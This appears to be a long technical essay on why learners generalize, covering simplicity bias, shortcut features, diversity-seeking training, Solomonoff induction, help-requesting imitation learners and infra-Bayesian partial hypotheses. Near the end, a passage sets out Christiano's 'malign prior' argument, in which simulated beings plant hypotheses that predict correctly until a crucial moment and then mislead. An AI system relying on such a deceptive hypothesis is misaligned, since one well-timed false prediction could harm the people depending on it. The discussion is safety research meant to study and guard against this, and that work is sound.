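| 256 | 8 | 0 | none |

A learner that considers every function of 20 features would need 1,048,576 labels, one for each input. Only 1,942 of these functions depend on at most two features, so a learner restricted to those could generalize from a small number of labels.

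### Preferring some hypotheses to others

A learner can keep all 256 functions and still generalize if it uses only the simplest ones that fit its labels, those that depend on the fewest features. After the original four labels, the only such function is b, so the intended concept is in the learner's hypothesis class but not in its effective hypothesis class.

*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard biases, which remove functions from a class, from soft ones, which keep them but steer training towards others. Further data can override a soft bias. In the example, a label for 010 would eliminate b and force the learner to consider two-feature functions. But the learner won't request that label, because its preferred hypotheses already agree on it.

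A learner has to prefer some hypotheses over others, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no algorithm can do well on every possible problem without strong assumptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that this matters less in practice, because real problems share a lot of structure and neural networks have biases that suit it. That is a good reason to expect networks to generalize well on average, but much less reason to expect one to learn a particular concept when a simpler rule fits the same examples.

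### What a network can represent and what training finds

Neural networks have a hypothesis class close to the class of all functions. Universal approximation theorems from 1989 show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. For yes/no inputs, a simple construction uses one hidden unit for each combination of inputs that should get a yes. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

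In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured how unevenly a network covers its hypothesis class. Their network had seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They set its weights at random up to 10¹⁰ times and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies fitted a formula that gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of outputs. The network generalized poorly when trained on complex target functions.

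Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* how such a bias sets the effective size of the hypothesis class. If a learner draws random weights until the network fits every training label, and each draw has probability p of producing the target function, the learner will try roughly 1/p distinct functions before it stops. The number of examples needed to generalize grows with the logarithm of 1/p. For a target that appears once in a million draws, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, compared with 128 for the full class of functions on seven inputs.

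Researchers still disagree about how much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent, the usual training method. Pakman and colleagues compared gradient descent with randomly sampling weights that fit the data, using small image classifiers with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that a different training method might not remove the bias. The architecture can change it, though. *Can Transformers Really Do It All* (2026) cites evidence that the bias depends on the choice of activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit.

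### When the simple rule is the wrong one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a real version of the tank parable. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other. Several standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers, although one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

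In another test, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while several complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of test cases right. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues found that, on their synthetic data, ensembles of separately trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature. A designer who trains several networks and asks a person only when they disagree could therefore miss some errors, because networks with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer.

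More recent experiments show that this bias can both help and hurt. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained two kinds of network on parity problems, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1, and the network has to discover which half of the bits matter. With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible inputs, and both kinds of network learned the correct rule from 8,000 examples. More than 2^57,000 functions fit those examples, so the networks' biases must have been the main reason they learned the correct one.

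Paren then combined one perfectly predictive parity with five easier ones that were each right only 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but mostly struggled to use the perfect parity once it had ten or more bits. They had learned a 16-bit parity when the easier ones were absent.

More data can help, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels, you can first describe a rule and then correct its mistakes. The expected cost in bits of using rule p on N examples, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, is

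L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description and D(p) is the average extra cost per label of its imperfect predictions. A complex rule becomes worthwhile when N exceeds its extra length divided by its savings per label.

Suppose the concept "contains a tank" takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a brightness rule. If the brightness rule is wrong on 2% of photographs, the learner will prefer the tank concept after about 35,000 examples. If the rule is wrong on one photograph in 10,000, the learner needs about 3.4 million examples. If every tank in the training data appears in sunshine, the brightness rule is 5,000 bits shorter and no less accurate on that data, so the learner will never prefer the tank concept, however much similar data it gets.

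Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits with added watermarks followed the predicted sequence of rules. Too much data could also do harm, because a network that had moved from colour to digit shape could later start using complicated watermarks, which predicted the training labels even better but might fail outside the training data.

Errors in the inputs can make a simpler rule the best one to learn. Suppose a person labels an input "yes" when it has both features a and b, each feature is present half the time, and the learner's record of each feature is wrong 30% of the time. When the record shows both features, both are really present only 49% of the time, so "always no" predicts the labels best. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which the true function and a much simpler one predicted the labels of noisy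 inputs almost equally well. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned the simpler one. The researchers could get them to learn the true function by rewarding functions that respond to small changes in the input, but only when the reward's strength was within a narrow range.

Designers also lack an agreed way to predict which rule will be simple for a network. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured compressibility, while Shah and colleagues counted the straight pieces in a decision boundary. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) treats the question as open and proposes another measure, the degree of nonlinearity.

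### Training networks to disagree

Another approach is to search deliberately for different rules that fit the same data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis that does this in two stages. It trains one network with several output heads, each of which acts as a hypothesis. The heads need labelled training data and a pool of unlabelled inputs from the setting where the system will be used. The first stage minimizes

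Σ fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(fᵢ)‖p(y)).

The first term is each head's prediction loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between pairs of heads on the unlabelled pool, which is zero when knowing one head's answers doesn't help predict the other's. The third penalizes each head when its mix of answers on the unlabelled pool differs from an expected mix p(y), which discourages it from giving nearly every input the same answer. The designer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

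Lee and colleagues trained the heads to give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a head that always contradicts another can still be using the same feature. In the second stage, a person labels a few of the inputs on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the most accurate head. If one head sorts pictures of cows and camels by animal and the other by background, one labelled picture of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between them.

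On Shah and colleagues' joined images, labeled by photograph, DivDis was more than 75% accurate when digits and photographs no longer matched. The other methods tested did no better than chance. Lee and colleagues also trained on pictures that always showed water birds over water and land birds over land, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the worst results. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Choosing the better network of an ordinary pair raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ.

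DivDis also reached 90.4% accuracy on tumour images from a hospital that was not in the training data, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method. Its gains were less consistent on photographs of celebrities. When the designers could tune each method using labels for the groups at risk, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, while a competing method, JTT, reached 81.1%. Without those labels, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and JTT fell to 40.6%.

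A related method, D-BAT, trains separate models one after another and pushes each new one to disagree with the earlier ones on the unlabelled inputs. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that D-BAT too can find the right feature when a shortcut predicts every training label.

### What the search depends on

The unlabelled pool has to contain inputs on which the shortcut and the intended concept disagree. In the small example, b and "a and b" differ only on 010 and 011. If the pool contains neither, two heads that compute these rules will agree on every input in it. For the tank classifier, the pool would need pictures of tanks in dim light or of empty woods in sunshine. Someone has to collect these pictures, but they don't need labels in advance.

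Even a pool that contains the right inputs can lead to the wrong alternative. Suppose one head has learned b from the original four labels, and the pool contains all eight inputs equally often. Of the 16 functions that fit the labels, only "a and c" is statistically independent of b, so DivDis's second term favours it over "a and b". The two heads then disagree on all four unlabelled inputs, and each is right about two of them. If the person labels all four, both heads score 50%, which at least shows that neither is correct.

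*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found the same sensitivity in real networks. DivDis worked best when the shortcut and the intended concept agreed on half of the pool, and D-BAT when they never agreed. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other proportions, and changing the number of hypotheses or the strength of the push for diversity did not recover the lost accuracy. In the example above, b and "a and b" agree on three quarters of the pool, which is neither method's best proportion.

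Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best also lowered performance by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues tried to close this gap by increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five, but this didn't meaningfully improve performance. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 hypotheses.

They also proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. For m unlabelled inputs, there can be 2m − 1 hypotheses that all fit the training data, where any two agree on at most half of the unlabelled inputs and none is more accurate on them than a coin toss. In the small example, which has four unlabelled inputs, there can be seven such hypotheses, each getting at most two inputs right. The method works in practice because training is more likely to produce some functions than others, so it still depends on the intended concept being fairly easy for the network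 to find.

Diversity-seeking training is therefore most useful when the network could learn a concept, such as the photographs in the joined images, but learns something simpler instead. It is less promising when the concept is hard to learn even without a simpler alternative. With 8,000 examples, Paren's transformer did no better than chance on a 22-bit parity, and training two heads to make different predictions would not supply the missing data.

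A richer hypothesis class cannot help if the network still has no way to represent the concept. Suppose the learner's sensors do not record feature a. The learner then receives 010 and 110 as the same input, although the person would answer no to the first and yes to the second. Every head must give both the same answer, however large the network is. If the person labels both, the contradiction may reveal that something is missing, but it could also look like a labelling mistake.

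## Universal priors as a way to guarantee realizability

The class of all 256 rules contained every possible concept, but a learner with no preference among them could not generalize. A universal prior is an attempt to cover the intended concept and still let the learner generalize. It gives positive weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more weight to those with shorter programs. This hypothesis class contains the intended concept if a program can compute it.

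### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of learner in 1964. It predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, and its hypotheses are all the computable probability distributions over sequences. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis ν, written K(ν), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each hypothesis gets a prior weight w(ν) of about 2^(−K(ν)), so every extra bit of program halves the weight. The learner predicts with the weighted average of all its hypotheses, called the mixture:

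ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the sequence x.

If the true distribution is μ, then μ is one of the terms in this sum. None of the terms is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) ≈ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This is the dominance inequality. It limits how improbable the mixture can make the data, compared with the truth. As Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains for yes/no sequences, taking logarithms gives a limit on the total KL divergence between the true predictions and the mixture's. The total is at most K(μ) ln 2 nats, however long the sequence is. If the truth gives "yes" a probability of y and the mixture gives it z, then 2(y − z)² is at most the divergence for that prediction. Adding up all the predictions gives

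expected total of (y − z)² < (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

plus a constant that depends on the programming language. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) have ln 2 in place of (ln 2)/2. They also count the error in the probability of "no", which is always the same size, so their totals are twice as large.

If the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 347, ignoring the constant. This limit holds even if the learner makes predictions forever, so its predictions must eventually approach the true probabilities. If the sequence has no randomness, the learner can give the right answer a probability of ½ or less at most about 1,000 times, because each such prediction uses up at least one of the 1,000 bits.

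However, the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. Suppose "contains a tank" takes 1,000 bits and a brightness rule takes 100. As long as the two rules agree on every picture, the brightness rule keeps its initial advantage of 2^900 to 1. When the first tank in dim light appears, a learner choosing between these two rules will be almost certain of the wrong answer. This mistake adds about 1 to the total squared error, whether it happens on the tenth picture or the ten-billionth.

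The learner must also receive the correct label after every prediction, including confident ones. If it requests labels only when its confidence is low, it won't request one for the tank in dim light.

The bound also assumes that a computable process generates the whole sequence, both inputs and labels. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it, while an adversary chooses the other bits in an uncomputable way. One common version of the universal mixture, whose probabilities can add up to less than one, may never reliably assign high probability to the copied bits. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, as Hutter does, fixes this for any deterministic computable rule. Whether it also works for noisy labels is an open problem.

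### A grain of truth

Game theorists say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true model some positive share of its weight. In the talk that MIRI published, Jessica Taylor uses a version for classifiers. Let P be the unknown distribution from which the true labelling rule is drawn, and Q the learner's prior. Her condition is that, for every rule f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k.

If P puts all its probability on one rule, Q must give that rule a weight of at least 1/k. A universal prior meets this condition for any computable rule, but k can be enormous. For a 1,000-bit rule, k is about 2^1,000, or 10^301.

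This is tolerable for prediction, because the error bound grows only with the logarithm of k, but the known guarantees for learners that ask for help are much more sensitive to k.

### Asking for help with a broad class

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a person, the demonstrator, in an environment that never restarts. It can use any countable class of models of her behaviour, including all programs that run in linear time. At each step it does the following:

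1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these top models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose one top model assigns action A a probability of 70% and action B 30%, and the other assigns them 60% and 40%. The learner takes A with probability 60% and B with probability 30%, and asks the remaining 10% of the time.

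As long as the true model is among the top models, the learner is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays among the top models with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that requests for help become rare. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the learner in charge, although the bound on its probability shrinks slowly as the event becomes rarer.

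They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner had 531,441 possible models of her, and the clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the learner asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations (about 487 per run), and no client quit.

The guarantee is much weaker than this result. Its limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10^50 for the travel agent and more than 10^1,200 for a demonstrator who takes 1,000 bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator choose every action at first, which should raise the true model's weight considerably unless most of the models behave almost identically during that time.

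Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier used a broad class to build a cautious reinforcement learning agent. The agent collects its most probable world models until their total posterior probability exceeds β, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to ask its mentor, it draws a world model and a mentor model from its posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor act if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

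They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking approaches zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause any event that has never happened before, even if nobody knows how to describe that event. The proof relies on false hypotheses in the class. For any event E that is simple enough to detect, the class contains a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before E can count against this model. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set, so the agent either avoids E or asks the mentor.

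β may need to be extremely close to 1, though. Suppose this model takes 50 bits more to describe than the true one, and the true one already has half of the posterior. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of failure, β must be within about 4 × 10^(−18) of 1, so the agent has to plan for almost every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out.

Both guarantees assume realizability. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the class contains every world model that a program can approximate from below, but then the agent is intractable. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption won't hold in many practical settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

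### Uncomputability

No program can compute the universal prior exactly, and any computable substitute loses the guarantee of realizability. For any learner that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each label is the opposite of the learner's prediction. A program can generate this sequence by running the learner, so the sequence is computable, but the learner gets every label wrong. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that Solomonoff's approach doesn't provide a universal prior on which to base science or AI, even though computable approximations exist.

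The best reply is that such sequences are contrived, and a learner only needs to cover concepts that people actually have. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one reader suggests a hypothesis set of all programs up to a fixed length and running time. The usual error bound then holds relative to every program within those limits. Another reader objects that a time limit will usually exclude our universe, which takes too much computation to simulate. This objection matters less if the target is a single concept such as "contains a tank".

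Li and Teng calculate how much error an approximation of the mixture can add, measuring the approximation's quality by η, the KL divergence from the exact mixture to the approximate one. Averaged over environments weighted by the prior, the extra error is of order η, but in a single environment μ it can be of order η · 2^(K(μ)). If K(μ) is 30 bits and η is 0.001 bits, that is about a million, compared with about 21 for the exact mixture by their way of counting.

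This happens because an approximation can make terrible predictions after an unusual opening while barely raising its average error. In an environment that always begins that way, the learner makes those predictions every time. Li and Teng suggest adding training data for important but rare tasks, which helps if the designer knows what those tasks are, but not if nobody thought to include the intended concept.

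### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language, or reference machine, it is written in. A fixed-length translator can convert programs from one universal language to another, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that the number of prediction errors therefore also changes only by a constant. The constant may not be small, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

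For a learner that acts, a bad choice of universal prior can do permanent damage. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. If that environment has about 99% of the weight, the agent never deviates as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward, so it never discovers that deviating is safe. This happens even though the prior is universal and gives the true environment positive weight.

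Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mentor who can do the exploring, and the agent uses hypotheses very similar to the dogmatic one as a safeguard.

A learner that chooses which labels to request has the same weakness as AIXI. If its reference machine makes the brightness rule very short, the learner may never request the labels that would correct it.

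### Learners inside the world they model

AIXI can't correctly model a world that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter explain that its actions are harder to compute than any environment in its class, so no hypothesis in the class matches a history that includes those actions. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that a learner can't hold a full model of a world that includes itself.

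But the dominance inequality gives a partial answer, because it holds for every hypothesis in the mixture, true or not. The mixture's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most that predictor's K times ln 2. If some computable predictor does well, the mixture will too, even in an uncomputable world. Without realizability, though, the posterior can oscillate forever, and the learner's estimates of hidden variables can be bad. This is a serious limitation when the aim is to learn what a person meant, which is a hidden variable if the learner sees only her labels.

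When learners model each other, realizability may even be logically impossible. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose each player believes the other's strategy belongs to the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is also in this class, so two such players can be right about each other. If the class also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

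Leike and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may also query the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. This could create a paradox if a program queried the oracle about its own more likely output and then gave the other one. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random, so both outputs have probability ½ and neither answer is wrong. The resulting class contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses. A computer can approximate the oracle with successively better guesses, but it cannot determine when a guess has become accurate.

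Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to the original problem, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. The 2025 paper proves that Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. In unknown games, the players must also explore by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from their posteriors.

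*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper's universal prior has a grain of truth in worlds that contain other such agents.

These results remove the logical obstacle, but the agents still need unlimited computing power. The logical obstacle could matter for a learner that asks questions, because people adapt to the systems they teach. If a person exaggerates her corrections because she expects the learner to underreact, an accurate model of her labels has to include her model of the learner.

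### The malign prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the universal prior could be dangerous even for pure prediction. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarizes the argument. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. These beings might realize that people elsewhere are using a universal prior to make important decisions. They could arrange for their universe to output a copy of those people's data, correct up to a crucial moment and false after it. The program that simulates their universe would be one of the hypotheses in the prior, and it would predict perfectly until that moment.

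This matters only if such programs have a substantial share of the weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why they might. The true hypothesis has to describe the laws of physics and also specify where in the universe the learner's data come from, which could take many bits. The simulators would only consider places where someone is making decisions, so their program can leave out much of that information. Solomonoff induction doesn't account for having to run on a computer that somebody built, so it has no built-in preference for such places.

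The same essay lists many obstacles. The simulators' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life quickly. The simulators need enormous computing power, a strong wish to influence other universes, and possibly a way to coordinate with rival simulators. Their program also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. The author guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and he isn't sure that the question matters for AI safety.

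Another critic, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe couldn't use it or simulate anyone who does. This objection is strong against a literal reading of the argument, but weaker if people use a computable approximation, because the simulators could run that too.

In the comments on the first essay, one defender of universal priors points out that the error bound allows only a limited number of mistakes. The reply is that a program of this kind needs only one well-timed mistake. The bound does permit this, since it doesn't restrict when errors occur or how much harm they do.

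Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner offers some protection against malign hypotheses. If the true model is among the top models when a malign one starts to deviate, the learner won't take the false action more often than the demonstrator would, and will ask for help instead. But α has to be well below the true model's weight, and each malign hypothesis could cause more requests for help.

### A true model of the labels

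Even if all these problems were solved, a universal prior would guarantee only a true model of the data. In Taylor's example of a cat-picture classifier, the "true answer" for an image is the probability that a human will label it a cat. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues' learner converges on what the demonstrator does, including her mistakes.

Random mistakes do little harm. If a person mislabels 2% of pictures at random, the best model is her intended concept plus some noise, and rounding its predictions to yes or no recovers the concept. Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose she can't see camouflaged tanks, which appear in 2% of the pictures, and labels those pictures "no tank". Encoding her labels using the intended concept plus 2% noise takes about 0.14 bits per label. The rule "tank, unless camouflaged" predicts her labels perfectly. If the exception takes 500 extra bits to describe,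 the learner will favour this rule after about 3,500 labels, and further labels of the same kind will make it more confident in the rule.

Asking her about the disputed pictures doesn't help. When the learner shows her a picture of a camouflaged tank, she honestly answers that there is no tank. The intended concept is still in the hypothesis class, but each of these answers lowers its weight.

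## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Richer classes and universal priors are both meant to include the complete truth. But a hypothesis can be true without being complete if it makes a limited claim and leaves everything else open. For example, if the concept is "a and b", the hypothesis "anything without feature a gets a no" is true, but it doesn't determine the answer when a is present.

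Suppose the five-rule learner also considers this partial rule, which gives "no" for the four inputs without a and allows either answer for the others. The learner now asks the person for a label unless all its remaining hypotheses give the same single answer. After the original four labels, rule b and the partial rule remain. They conflict on 010 and 011, so the learner asks about whichever arrives first, and the person's "no" eliminates b.

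Truthful labels cannot contradict a true partial rule, so it always stays in the version space. If all the hypotheses there agree on an answer, the partial rule gives that answer too, so the unanimous answer must be right. However, the partial rule gives no answer for inputs with feature a, so the learner has to ask about every one of them.

Partial hypotheses weaken the realizability assumption but don't remove it, because at least one of them still has to be true. Suppose the partial rule were "nothing without feature c gets a yes". It also fits the original four labels, and once a label for 010 eliminates b, it is the only hypothesis left. The learner would then answer "no" to 110 without asking, although the person would have said yes. A designer can always guarantee a true hypothesis by adding one that allows either answer for every input, but a learner with that hypothesis has to ask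 about every input.

### Credal sets and the worst case

When outcomes are uncertain, a partial claim becomes a set of probability distributions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of distributions, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. An agent with a credal set can choose by the maximin rule, which selects the action whose lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set is highest.

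Kosoy illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red less if the ball comes from the second urn, and the same goes for black. No single prior can explain this, because under any single prior the values of the two bets on each urn add up to $100. Suppose instead that a credal set includes every chance of red from 40% to 60% for the second urn. Each bet on that urn is then worth $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. Holding both bets on the second urn is still worth $100, because one of them always pays.

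*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a case where this caution helps. Omega, a powerful predictor, asks Bob one of two yes/no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". Bob can refuse to bet, or he can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Whatever single distribution Bob believes, one of the answers seems at least 50% likely, so betting seems worth at least 5 cents. But Omega foresees Bob's replies and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. If the answers to the two questions are independent, Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. An agent whose credal set covers every way Omega might choose would refuse to bet.

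### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, writing as Vanessa and Diffractor, built a theory of learning on such sets in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They wanted guarantees for a learner that can't hold a full model of its world, as long as the world has some simple properties the learner can exploit, such as "every other bit is a 0". The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions over sequences with this property, and it is true even if no program could compute the remaining bits.

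For an agent that acts, a hypothesis is roughly a set of environments. The agent plans as if an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, will pick the worst environment in the set. It can also put an ordinary prior over several such hypotheses, so it assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis does not specify.

Updating these sets is harder than it looks. In one of the post's examples, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent could be in either of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the result and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

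Before the toss, the agent can see that it should say "tails" whenever the coin lands tails. Its two remaining plans have these expected rewards:

| If the coin lands heads, say | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets the other branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With those amounts added, the agent faces the same table as before and still says "tails".

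Each member of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore consists of a scaled probability distribution, λμ, over what can still happen, and a number, b, for the value from branches that are no longer possible. A member's value for a reward function f is λE_μ[f] + b, and the hypothesis's value is the lowest among its members. If the agent has only one such pair, the update is the same as Bayes' rule.

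### What the regret bounds promise

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove guarantees for agents that have to learn which partial hypothesis is true. In their setting, a hypothesis M gives each action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. An environment satisfies M if every outcome distribution it uses lies in the set for the chosen action. It can switch between distributions in that set however it likes, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. Over T rounds, the agent's regret against M is

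T · (the best worst-case expected reward under M) − (the agent's expected total reward),

for whichever environment satisfying M makes this largest.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Each round, an unknown mechanism sets the chance of winning a reward of 1, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The best worst-case expected reward is 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. An agent with a regret of at most 300 would therefore expect to collect at least 3,700, whatever the mechanism does within those limits.

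This target is modest because the second machine could pay out as much as 8,000. Kosoy acknowledges that the approach requires accepting a weaker notion of regret. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them does about as well as the best outcome that any of them guarantees. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that the first machine's chance is always at least 0.6, the target rises to 6,000.

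In the cases Appel and Kosoy work out in detail, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Unlike the guarantees for agnostic active learning, these bounds hold even if an adversary responds to the agent. However, they require at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses to be true.

In a traffic-light example from Kosoy's 2024 work, residents of a neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, depending on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total number of these trips, but not how they split between the two destinations. The learner can estimate the total and choose light timings that work for the worst split, without predicting where people will go.

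### Answers with more than one label

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies partial hypotheses about labels, without probabilities. Each hypothesis h gives an input x a set h(x) of allowed labels. For a car, physics limits where it can be a moment later, and the driver decides among the remaining possibilities. The learner also answers with a set, α, and then sees the actual label, y. Its answer is correct if

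y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x),

where h\* is the true hypothesis. Leaving out the actual label is an overconfidence mistake, and including a label that h\* rules out is an underconfidence mistake. The learner therefore can't protect itself by always answering "yes or no".

The main theorem covers any hypothesis class with a finite set of labels. Over N rounds, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee either stays below a fixed limit, grows like √N (up to logarithmic factors), or grows in proportion to N. Only the first and last of these patterns occur in ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis allows one label per input.

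One of Kosoy's examples shows where √N comes from. Each hypothesis picks out one special input that always gets a "yes", and allows either label for every other input. An input that has received only "yes" so far might be the special one, or its labels might be a coincidence. A learner that keeps answering "yes or no" will be underconfident every time the special input appears, and no label will ever reveal the mistake. If it switches to "yes" too soon, it will be overconfident about other inputs.

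Over 10,000 rounds, a learner can use a simple compromise: it answers "yes or no" the first 100 times an input appears, and "yes" after that unless the input has ever received a "no". The special input causes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes. Fewer than 100 inputs can appear more than 100 times, and each causes at most one overconfidence mistake, so the learner makes fewer than 200 mistakes in total. By Kosoy's lower bound, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

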